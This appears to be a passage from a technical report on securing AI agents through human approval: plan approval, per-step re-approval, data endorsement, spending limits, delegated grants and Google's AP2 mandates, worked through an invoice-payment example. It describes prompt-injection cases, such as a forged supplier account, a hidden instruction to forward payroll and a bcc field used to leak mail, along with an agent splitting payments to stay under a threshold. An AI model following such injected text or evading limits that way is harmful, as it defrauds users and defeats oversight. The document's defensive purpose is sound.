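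In the notation of the previous section, fixing the plan settles each tool tᵢ and each function fᵢ before any result exists, but the results r can still be anything, so the set Cᵢ of possible calls is as large as before. Restricting the types makes Cᵢ smaller. Reading before asking can reduce it to a single call, as it does for Alder.

The techniques therefore work best together. The model first writes the whole plan without seeing any invoice. Software then runs steps 1 to 3 and puts the results into step 4. Only after that does the user decide, seeing exact amounts and accounts in steps that no invoice could have influenced. None of SPA's six kinds of step waits for a person, so a designer would have to add a pause before the payments.

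SPA uses its policy check to guard against false values. If payments require trusted amounts, SPA would reject the invoice plan before reading anything. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could avoid this rejection by marking specific data as trusted after an explicit check.

### What it costs in completed tasks

Girrens and Wang ran SPA on AgentDojo with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano. Without the policy check, SPA completed 53.0% of the tasks, and attackers succeeded in 0.4% of 949 attempts. With the check, no attack succeeded, but SPA completed only 29.0% of the tasks. The check stopped about 53% of runs, typically because a plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that required a more trusted argument. The main results don't include an unprotected agent, so they show how much the check reduced task completion but not whether fixing the steps in advance also reduced it.

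The low success rate for attackers is encouraging, but it is little evidence that a fixed plan protects against forged invoices. Most attacks in AgentDojo try to get the agent to follow an instruction, which is the kind of attack a fixed plan resists best.

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a protected agent that chooses each action after seeing the last result. On the same 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attack under way, CaMeL completed 29 and the step-by-step agent completed 59. CaMeL was safer, with no successful attacks in 629 attempts. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the test, and designs like CaMeL depend heavily on good tool descriptions, so it might complete more tasks in another setup.

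Other researchers disagree about how large the loss is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also lost the most completed tasks on four of the models. However, in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a step-by-step agent with strict rules about where data may go completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. Because a flexible agent with strict data rules did no better, much of the loss probably comes from the rules. SPA's fall from 53.0% to 29.0% also suggests this, because its steps were fixed in both conditions.

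### Tasks whose next action depends on a result

Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user lets outside content decide. Some requests specify the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one that the user supplies. Others specify the action but leave details such as the amount to a document, as in "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt". In the most open requests, which Costa and colleagues would call data dependent, the content determines the action itself, as with a request to do everything on a to-do list. A fixed plan can handle the bill, because the steps are always to read the file and then pay, but it can't handle the to-do list.

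Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require planning during the run, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require it, covering shopping, work on the code-sharing site GitHub, and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, and each includes a helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a login prompt on a checkout page.

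Li and colleagues tried ten defences. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them, with no defence and with three that rely on an initial plan:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 52% | 60% | 10% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 37% | 33% | 12% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

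Tool Filter chooses at the start which tools the agent may use, and it usually removed some that the agent later needed. DRIFT also starts from a plan but can accept some departures from it during the run. It kept more than half of the unprotected agent's successes on the three commercial models. CaMeL completed no tasks and let no attack succeed, which is the same result an agent that did nothing would get.

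The models in the table are old. Li and colleagues chose them because newer ones have probably seen the standard attacks in training. They also tested others, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and CaMeL again completed no tasks, because even a better model can't plan around information that doesn't exist yet. But every task in the benchmark needs an action that the planner could not have known about, so the zero doesn't measure CaMeL's success rate on everyday work. Paying three invoices is much more like the bill task in AgentDojo than like the tasks in this benchmark.

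A planner can try to foresee more possibilities and write a branch for each. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost anything may appear next. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a language model's judgement. Few people would read such a plan closely before approving it, and those who did would still not know which branches the agent would take.

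Giving agents alternative routes helps them finish more tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which can use direct tool calls or the screen, and can switch if one fails. It completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for an earlier system by Foerster and colleagues, but still failed more than half.

Neither approach lets the agent ask a person when it reaches something the plan didn't cover. In AgentDyn, many agents often stopped for confirmation at an unexpected action, such as requesting a one-time password by email. This lowered their scores because nobody was there to answer, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking.

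## Asking again at a dependent step

When a result differs from what the plan assumed, the agent can ask for approval again instead of guessing. In the invoice run, the user could then see the 940 euros and the unfamiliar account before any money went to Birch. This only helps if the user notices the problem, and studies suggest that people often don't.

### The procedure

Re-approval of a dependent step has five parts:

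1. **Pause.** The application holds the call once every argument has a value and before the tool runs.
2. **Show.** The person sees the exact call, the original request and where each value came from.
3. **Answer.** The person approves the call, rejects it or corrects it.
4. **Bind.** Software ties the approval to that tool with those arguments, for one use.
5. **Continue.** The tool runs, and the agent goes on until it reaches the next step that needs a pause.

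The application needs its own record of the tool call, because an agent following an injected instruction may misdescribe what it is about to do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an approval screen quote the user's original restriction word for word and show the tool, file and recipient as software recorded them. The screen should also state the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, with a link to evidence the person can open.

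If the agent proposed paying the account on Birch's invoice, the screen could look like this:

| Part of the screen | What the user sees |
| --- | --- |
| Original request | Pay this month's invoices from Alder, Birch and Cedar, and email a summary to the finance lead |
| Exact call | Pay 940 euros to Birch, with the full account number |
| Source of the amount | Birch's invoice, which came from outside the company |
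| Source of the account | The same invoice. The company register lists a different account |
| Effect | 940 euros would go to an account that the register does not list for Birch |

If the register look-up had failed, the screen should mention the failure. A blank space would be easy to mistake for good news.

People can be given several ways to answer. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), participants could let a proposed action proceed, give written feedback to get a different proposal, or choose the tool and fill in the arguments themselves. The last option suits Birch's invoice, because the user could phone Birch and then enter the confirmed account. Written feedback depends on the model understanding the correction. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that redirecting an agent during a run didn't get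 it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This is one person's experience with an agent from 2025, but it is a reason to let people change a value directly.

A rejection can also be ambiguous. "No" to Birch's payment might mean "not to this account" or "don't pay Birch at all". If the agent assumes the first meaning, it may try another account. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separate ways to reject a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

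Binding prevents the agent from getting approval for one call and making another. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. Plan approval covers the whole set Cᵢ of calls that step i could produce, but re-approval covers only one of them, so software can store that call and compare it with the outgoing call immediately before the tool runs. If anything differs, the person has to decide again. The approval should also expire after one use, so that a single approval of 1,180 euros for Alder can't be used to pay Alder twice.

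### How many questions the invoice run needs

The number of questions depends on which calls require a pause and whether the user can answer several at once:

| When the agent asks | Questions after plan approval |
| --- | --- |
| Before every dependent call | 7 (three readings, three payments and one email) |
| Before every dependent call that sends money or a message | 4 (three payments and one email) |
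| The same, with all three payments on one screen | 2 |
| The same, with the wording of the summary fixed in advance | 1 |

With seven questions, the user would have to confirm three times that the agent may open the invoices it is supposed to pay. Those three questions add nothing, and they get the user into the habit of clicking "approve" before the payments come up.

Putting the payments on one screen also gives the user information they wouldn't see if asked about each payment separately, such as the total of 4,430 euros. But the user must be able to approve or reject each payment separately, or they'd have to reject Alder's and Cedar's invoices to stop Birch's. A single screen doesn't help much with a long loop, because few people would check every row in a list of forty payments.

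If the agent reads the invoices before it asks for plan approval, as suggested in the previous section, the user sees the exact payments to Alder and Cedar in the plan. The agent then needs to ask again only about Birch and any values that have changed since.

### Approving actions or endorsing data

The agent can also ask for endorsement, which makes untrusted data count as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, PRUDENTIA, that can request either endorsement of data or approval of an action.

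PRUDENTIA first hides untrusted text behind a variable name, as in the design by Costa and colleagues in the first section. If it needs to read the text to decide what to do next, it has two options:

- **Read without endorsement.** The text enters the agent's working context, which then counts as untrusted for the rest of the run. Every consequential call that requires a trusted context now needs approval.
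- **Ask for endorsement.** If the user agrees, software changes the label on the text from untrusted to trusted. The context stays trusted, so later calls can go ahead without approval.

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email that contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten after asking once, but if it reads the email without that endorsement, it has to ask ten times.

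Endorsement saves questions when one text leads to many actions, but it can add questions when many texts lead to one action. If an agent adds up forty receipts for a single expense claim, approving the claim takes one question, while endorsing each receipt takes forty. The invoice run has three invoices and three payments, so endorsing each invoice saves no questions.

PRUDENTIA can complete some tasks without asking the user anything. In one example, a user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The agent reads the calendar entries and the email containing the link without endorsement, because it only has to display the results. This works only if the agent picks the right email, since a link from a fraudulent one would reach the user without any warning.

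### What endorsement gives up

The ten-item example assumes that the email is harmless. If someone had hidden an eleventh item telling the agent to forward the payroll, endorsing the email would make that item trusted too, and the agent could carry it out without asking again. With individual approvals, the user would at least see a request to send the payroll before the agent sent it.

A user who endorses a text also has to predict what the agent will do with it. As with plan approval, the user decides before the actual calls exist. The user may read all ten items carefully and still not foresee that the agent will misunderstand the fourth.

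Endorsement doesn't protect against the agent's mistakes, either. If the user endorses Alder's invoice and the agent misreads 1,180 euros as 11,800, the wrong amount still comes from trusted data. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. The checks don't detect when a model invents a value or misinterprets the task.

The definition in the first section limits an endorsement to a defined purpose, but in PRUDENTIA the new label has no such limit. Any later call that requires a trusted context no longer needs approval, even if it has nothing to do with the list.

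Kolluri and colleagues considered giving PRUDENTIA a similar option for confidential data, letting the user declare a secret document safe to share. They decided against it because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, which the user can judge better when approving each call. The same argument seems to apply to Birch's invoice, since the user might reasonably trust it for the amount but not for the account. An endorsement that covered only one field for one purpose would be safer.

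For long lists, a designer could combine endorsement with the previous section's split into two plans. The user would answer two questions, first endorsing the email so that the agent can read it, then approving the ten exact actions together.

### Counting questions across many tasks

Kolluri and colleagues use two measures to compare how much different agents rely on people. For each task i, let v(τᵢ) be the number of calls in the agent's run τᵢ that break the label policy and therefore need human approval. With n tasks in total:

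*Human-in-the-loop load* = the sum of v(τᵢ) over all completed tasks

*TCR@k* = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

The first measure is the total number of human interventions on tasks that the agent completed. The second, TCR@k (task completion rate), is the share of all tasks that the agent completed with at most k interventions each. TCR@0 counts only tasks completed without intervention, and TCR@∞ counts every completed task. If the invoice run needed one approval for each of its three payments, it would count towards TCR@3 but not TCR@2.

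The second measure also changes how to interpret some results from the previous section. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies allowed protected agents no interventions but compared them with unprotected agents that could act as if they had unlimited approval. Some tasks counted as lost to security might need only a person's answer to be completed.

Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asked before every consequential call. The second added label checks and asked only when a call failed them. The third was FIDES, an existing system that hides untrusted data behind variables but knows nothing about the policy when it plans. PRUDENTIA was built on FIDES, and it knows the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that avoids questions. The results are averages over five repetitions:

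| Agent | o3-mini: interventions | o3-mini: TCR@0 | o3-mini: TCR@∞ | GPT-5: interventions | GPT-5: TCR@0 | GPT-5: TCR@∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% | 62.5% | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

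With o3-mini, label checks alone removed about a third of the interventions without changing the number of tasks completed. PRUDENTIA needed 16.4 interventions and FIDES needed 18.8, a difference within the variation between repetitions, but PRUDENTIA completed more tasks without asking. The difference in interventions was much larger with GPT-5, where PRUDENTIA needed 7.3 and FIDES needed 41.3.

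With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed more interventions than FIDES (23.8 compared with 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without asking. All these models are old, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current agents. PRUDENTIA also costs more to run, averaging 3.9 cents per banking task with GPT-4o, compared with 0.4 cents for the basic agent with label checks, although Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

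An agent may not need to ask when no step depends on untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated websites, and it needed no interventions. The basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 interventions per task, depending on the website and the model, because it asked before every click or keystroke that might matter.

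AgentDojo probably makes re-approval look less tiring than it would be in a long agent run. With o3-mini, allowing one intervention per task raised the basic agent's completion rate from 24.3% to 54.4%, and allowing any number raised it only to 62.5%. Most of the tasks it could complete therefore needed no more than one question. Kolluri and colleagues also exclude questions on failed tasks from the load, because failed agents mostly kept repeating blocked actions and a person would have stopped them. But a real user would have had to answer at least some of those questions before stopping the agent.

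The bigger limitation is that Kolluri and colleagues did not test with people. They assume that a person would approve the calls in successful runs and stop any call that came from a prompt injection. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

### Whether people notice a forbidden action

Hossain and colleagues tested how well people answer these questions, focusing on actions that look harmless until someone considers the earlier steps. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a note from a vendor lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but the file contains the invoice rows that the user wanted to withhold.

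They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens:

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact arguments:** the description and the tool's actual arguments.
- **Chronological log:** the arguments, the user's original instructions and a full list of events in time order.
- **Cumulative Consent Ledger:** the same facts as the log, arranged around the effect of the action.

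For report.csv, the ledger would state that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the proposed email would send it to the auditor. It wouldn't describe this as a violation, because participants had to judge that for themselves. Each participant made 12 decisions, six about legitimate actions and six about forbidden ones. This gave 960 decisions in total, with 120 of each kind per screen:

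| Screen | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the forbidden actions. Showing the exact arguments, the instructions and the history reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, which was most of the improvement.

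Rearranging the same facts into the ledger reduced them by another 8.3 points. After adjusting for factors such as task type and question order, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. They also had not preregistered their analysis. The evidence for showing the facts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for arranging them in a ledger.

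People also approved fewer legitimate actions as the screens became more detailed, down from 110 out of 120 to 103. Some of the drop in unsafe approvals might therefore come from people being more cautious in general. In the invoice run, a more cautious person might occasionally refuse a legitimate payment to Cedar. That does less harm than paying a thief, but it would be a nuisance if it happened every month.

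The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 out of 30 such actions with either screen. The groups are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a long chain, and they suggest showing it as a diagram or step by step. The invoice run could produce a similar case if the agent had permission to edit the company register. A false invoice might lead the agent to update Birch's account there, and the payment screen would then correctly show that the two accounts matched. The user would need to know that the agent had just changed the register.

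The result could be better or worse in real use. The volunteers were unpaid and reviewed somebody else's tasks, so they may have cared less than people spending their own money. But half of the actions they saw were forbidden. People who use agents at work would rarely see a forbidden action and might well be less attentive.

The participants also received accurate statements about what each action would do. In a real ledger, software must work out these effects from a record of the agent's earlier actions. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor separately on 120 forbidden actions. It detected 107, missed seven and classified the other six as having too little evidence to judge. When it could see only part of the record, it detected 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps.

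The monitor was also effective without a person. Among 120 runs under attack, the number in which a forbidden action went through fell from 52 to 6 with one small open model, and from 58 to 7 with another. But each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block what it can clearly identify and refer uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. This would also reduce the number of questions the person has to answer.

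### Whether people notice a bad plan

He and colleagues studied how people judge both plans and individual steps. They had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. Some participants could edit its plan, some could check and correct each action during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

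The currency task is the clearest example of people trusting a bad plan. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. The agent never completed the task correctly unless someone edited the plan. In the groups that couldn't edit it, 80% to 89% of participants trusted it to give the right result. Trust in the same groups ranged from 81% to 97% for the three tasks with good plans, so it gave almost no indication of whether a plan would work.

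He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked, as they were neatly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their plans are probably even more convincing, so this may not have become easier for people.

Letting participants edit the plan raised the share of correct results on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. On an alarm-setting task that began with a good plan, it lowered the share from between 89% and 95% to between 75% and 82%. Across all six tasks, the differences between the groups were small and not statistically significant. The agent succeeded in 54% of runs without help and in 56% when people could intervene at both stages.

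Checking individual actions helped most with the trip. The plan was good, but at one step the agent had to choose from suggested itineraries, and it often chose one that didn't match the request. This is a dependent step because the suggestions didn't exist when the agent wrote the plan. The agent succeeded in 3% to 6% of runs when nobody checked its actions, and in 22% to 23% when participants checked each one.

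That is a large improvement, but more than three-quarters of those runs still failed even though a person had the chance to correct them. He and colleagues explain that participants had to compare the itinerary with the task description to notice the mistake, and many evidently did not. This is a good reason to put the user's request next to the proposed action, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, so that people don't have to remember it or look for it.

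Of 717 runs that started with a high-quality plan, 235 ended with the wrong result. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right tools but gave at least one of them a wrong value. In another 48.5%, it could not produce a valid action. The other 2.6% involved the wrong tool. A current model would fail less often, but someone who has approved a sound plan still hasn't checked the values the agent will put into it.

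Participants also found the extra involvement demanding, and they felt less confident in the parts they had helped with. They couldn't change the plan once the run had started, so if they realised during the run that an exchange was missing, they couldn't add it. The screen for a dependent step should therefore let people go back and change the plan as well as answer the question.

Without a pause, people may not notice a problem during the run. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents work. When reviewing the results, several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. In the invoice run, someone with this habit would see "pay each invoice" in the plan and assume the agent had paid the right accounts.

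### When people stop reading the questions

The participants in these experiments answered questions for less than an hour. People who use agents every day see far more questions, and they gradually stop paying attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. In August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *Let the Agent Do It?* quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

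Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which people should approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. It would be more useful to know how often people approve dangerous commands. Hyrax, a blog that discusses Anthropic's data, reports a test in which people caught a dangerous command in only 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model that reviews actions in auto mode caught 89%. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic was using the data to explain why it had made auto mode the default, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

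Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts, and concludes that developers read plans carefully but click through prompts automatically. That may be partly true, but users often reject a plan just to request changes, while most prompts are for commands they have no reason to refuse. The currency task also shows that people can read a plan and still miss what is wrong with it. If Hyrax is right, though, a disadvantage of re-approval is that users may click through a question about Birch's account, because it appears in the middle of a run and looks like all the other prompts.

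In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they say.

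Still, the answers suggest that a question gets more attention if it is rare and clearly concerns something unusual. Users can write rules in advance to remove some routine questions, and the screen can highlight what is unusual in the rest. In the invoice run, the agent could ask about all three payments at once, with Birch's at the top and the two different accounts side by side. A bulk approval button should cover only Alder and Cedar, so that paying Birch requires a separate decision.

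## Setting limits on open values in advance

With a parameter envelope, the user limits each open value when approving the plan, so they have fewer questions to answer during the run. Someone approving the invoice plan doesn't know what Alder will charge, but probably knows that no supplier should receive 10,000 euros.

### Kinds of limit

Six kinds of limit cover most open values:

| Kind of limit | Example in the invoice plan | What the software needs |
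| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | The account is the one the company register lists for that supplier | A register the agent can't edit |
| List | The supplier is Alder, Birch or Cedar | The complete list at approval |
| Range | The amount is above zero and at most 2,000 euros | The unit and the currency |
| Number of uses | Each supplier receives one payment | A count of earlier payments |
| Running total | All payments together come to at most 4,500 euros | A record of earlier amounts |
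| Expiry | No payment goes out after Friday | A clock the agent can't change |

An exact match is the strictest of these limits. The plan still leaves the account open, but only one account per supplier can pass. A limit can also restrict which sources a value may come from.

Software can check a match, a list or a range by looking at one call. In the notation used earlier, these limits remove calls from the set Cᵢ that step i could produce. A count or a total applies to a whole series of calls, so the software has to remember what has already happened. If the payments so far are x₁, …, xₖ₋₁ and the total limit is T, the next payment xₖ passes only if

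x₁ + … + xₖ₋₁ + xₖ ≤ T

A payment of 2,000 euros might therefore pass at the start of a run and fail at the end.

### An envelope for the invoice run

Suppose the user approves the original five-step plan with four limits on step 4. Each payment may be at most 2,000 euros, and all payments together at most 4,500. Each supplier may receive one payment, and the account must equal the one in the register. The agent then finds the three invoices:

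| Invoice | At most 2,000 euros | Account equals register | First payment to supplier | Total if paid | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder, 1,180 euros | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1,180 euros | Paid |
| Birch, 940 euros | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | 2,120 euros | Refused |
| Cedar, 2,310 euros | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | 3,490 euros | Refused |

Only Alder is paid. The user would want Birch's payment refused, but Cedar's invoice is genuine, and its payment fails only because the user guessed 310 euros too low. The total for all three payments, 4,430 euros, would not have been a problem.

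People who set limits before seeing the values will sometimes make this mistake. A limit of 2,500 euros per payment would have let Cedar's invoice through, but it would also have increased the possible loss from a wrong amount on any other invoice. Separate limits for each supplier would fit better but require a longer form.

An envelope limits how much damage a wrong value can do, but many wrong values still pass. If the agent misread Alder's 1,180 euros as 1,810, the payment would meet all four limits. Without the envelope, the agent could send any amount to any account. With it, the worst outcome is 4,500 euros going to the registered accounts of three real suppliers, who would probably return an overpayment.

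### Why a limit per payment needs a total and a count

Suppose the user had set only the limit of 2,000 euros per payment, and Alder's bookkeeper had typed the extra zero. The software would refuse a payment of 11,800 euros but accept the same amount split into five payments of 2,000 and one of 1,800. Even without an attack, an agent that learns that large payments fail might well try smaller ones to finish its task.

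A total of 4,500 euros would stop the series at the third payment, and a limit of one payment per supplier would stop it at the second. It is worth having both, because each misses something:

- **A total without a count.** If the mailbox also contains a reminder with Alder's invoice attached, the agent could pay 1,180 euros twice. That makes 2,360 euros, well within the total.
- **A count without a total.** Three suppliers could each receive 2,000 euros. That makes 6,000 euros, which is 1,500 more than the user was willing to spend.

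*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's calls and asks for approval above a threshold. In simulations, a scripted agent split one large payment into pieces below the threshold. This always succeeded when there was no limit on the total, and adding a limit stopped it every time.

A count per supplier also depends on a fixed list of suppliers. The documentation for Dakota, a payments service, describes this problem for a permission that gives each payee a separate budget. Adding a payee increases the total the agent can spend, even though nobody has changed an amount. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the permission has an overall limit on the amount or the number of payments. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

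With a limit on the running total, the order of payments can affect which ones go through. Suppose all three accounts had matched, with a limit of 2,500 euros per payment and 4,000 in total. Whichever payment the agent attempted last would fail, so the order of the emails could determine which supplier went unpaid. Checking the three payments together before sending any of them avoids this.

If the software checks two payments at the same moment, both may pass even if together they exceed the limit, because the running total doesn't include either one yet. To prevent this, the software should reserve each amount before sending the money and release the reservation if the payment fails.

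### Delegated grants

A user can also set limits while approving a specific call, by allowing similar calls later. Kodathala and colleagues call this a *delegated grant*. Their system, ASU, shows the user a card with the exact call and, in some cases, a box labelled "allow similar". If the user ticks it, a later call can run without a question if every argument matches what the user approved, except in fields that the grant explicitly allows to vary within a bound. The grant covers at most n uses and has an expiry.

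In symbols, let a* be the approved arguments and F the set of freed fields, where each field f in F has a set Bf of permitted values. A later call with arguments a may run only if all of these hold:

- a has no fields that a* lacks, and none are missing
- aₖ = a*ₖ for every field k outside F
- a_f is in Bf for every field f in F
- the agent has used the grant fewer than n times
- the grant has not expired.

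ASU can leave open only two kinds of field: amounts up to a cap and free text up to a certain length. It never leaves open recipients, accounts, file paths or web addresses. Each grant also has a cap on the total and covers one tool in one session.

A grant starts from a call the user has seen, rather than from a plan with values missing, as an envelope does. This makes grants safer but less flexible. After approving the payment of 1,180 euros to Alder, the user could allow further payments to Alder's account, but that grant would not cover Birch or Cedar. In the invoice run, each supplier gets one payment, so the user would still be asked about every payment. Grants would help if Alder sent a separate invoice for every delivery. When Kodathala and colleagues replayed tasks from AgentDojo, grants made no difference, because none of its tasks repeats a similar action.

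Separate software, on a machine the agent can't reach, builds the grant from the approved call, and the user's phone signs the grant's limits together with the approval. Kodathala and colleagues modelled this in Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, and proved that the agent can't use a grant for a larger amount or more often than the user allowed. The proof assumes, among other things, that the user decides from the facts on the card and not from the agent's explanation. It doesn't cover free text, such as the message to the recipient of a payment.

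Grants also make the quality of the original decision matter more. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tried to reuse a permission for a different recipient. When the approver read the cards but sometimes overlooked a changed detail, the attempt succeeded 20% of the time without grants and never with them. When the approver often clicked "approve" without reading, grants raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved the later uses. The researchers chose the approvers' error rates, so the figures illustrate the effect but don't measure real people's behavior.

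### Why software must refuse unlisted arguments

A later call must have the same fields as the approved one, a condition that is easy to overlook. The four limits on step 4 cover the amount, the account, the supplier and the number of payments, but the payment tool may accept other arguments, such as a currency, a second payee or an extra fee. If the software checks only the arguments that have limits, the agent can set the others to any value.

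In step 5, the user has fixed the email's recipient as the finance lead, and a check of the "to" field will confirm it. But most email tools also accept a "bcc" field for hidden copies, so an agent following an injected instruction could add an outside address there and still pass the check.

It is safer to list the allowed arguments and refuse all others than to list the dangerous ones, because the tool's developer may add a new dangerous argument next month. ASU lists the allowed arguments for each tool, with their types, and refuses any call that contains another argument. It also allows at most one amount and one currency per call, so a call can't carry two amounts that cancel out when software adds them up.

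Limits set in advance occasionally block harmless actions. If the bank adds a field for a reference number, payments that include it will fail until somebody updates the list. A person can fix this in minutes, and no money goes to the wrong place in the meantime.

### Open mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

When the limits a user approved are stored only in one company's software, an outside merchant or card network can't see them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the limits in a signed document that other companies can check. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

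AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than 1,000 dollars. The user won't be there when the agent buys them. Under version 0.2 of the protocol, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts an *open mandate*, which contains limits but no specific transaction.
2. The user reads and approves it on a *trusted surface*, a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model. The result is a signed mandate that only this agent can use.
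3. The agent finds tickets and signs a *closed mandate*, which contains the exact merchant, amount and method of payment.
4. The *credential provider*, the company that supplies the payment details, compares the closed mandate with the open one before releasing them. The payment network does the same if it is involved. The merchant separately checks the items in the basket.
5. The agent receives receipts and narrows the open mandate accordingly, often so far that it can't use the mandate again.

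The comparison in step 4 follows rules in AP2's *Agent Authorization*. Any value fixed in the open mandate must be unchanged in the closed one, as Terraform requires for known values. The closed mandate must also satisfy every limit. If the checking software doesn't recognise a kind of limit, it must treat that limit as failed, since otherwise old software would ignore any new kind.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the available limits. Most of the invoice envelope has an equivalent, but two parts do not:

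| Limit in the invoice envelope | Equivalent in an open payment mandate |
| --- | --- |
| At most 2,000 euros per payment | Amount range |
| At most 4,500 euros in total | Budget |
| Only Alder, Birch and Cedar | Allowed payees |
| One payment per supplier | None. The maximum number of uses applies to the whole mandate |
| Account equals the register | None. The mandate identifies payees as merchants, by details such as a name and website |

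A user could write a single-use mandate for each supplier. But each mandate would have its own budget, so something else would have to enforce the total of 4,500 euros. Another problem with using AP2 for the invoice run is that a closed payment mandate refers to a checkout signed by the merchant, and an emailed invoice isn't one. The initial version also supports payments that the merchant collects, such as card payments, while real-time bank transfers are still on the roadmap.

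Some conditions are hard to express as limits. "No more than 1,000 dollars" can be written as an amount range, but "close to the main stage" would have to be written as a list of acceptable tickets. If a merchant or credential provider can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve that exact purchase.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends setting the expiry to the shortest time that lets the agent finish its task. For the invoice run that might be an hour, since the agent only has to read three emails and make three payments.

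A developer who confuses cents with dollars could also set a limit a hundred times too high or too low. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example beside that definition gives a maximum of 100.50. AP2's example of a budget is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. The approval screen should show every limit in ordinary currency, and the developer should test each limit with payments just above and just below it.

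### Who keeps the running total

Under AP2, a payment is within budget if it and all earlier payments under the same mandate add up to no more than the maximum. After approving a payment, the software must add its amount to the running total. The definition doesn't specify which company is responsible for storing that total.

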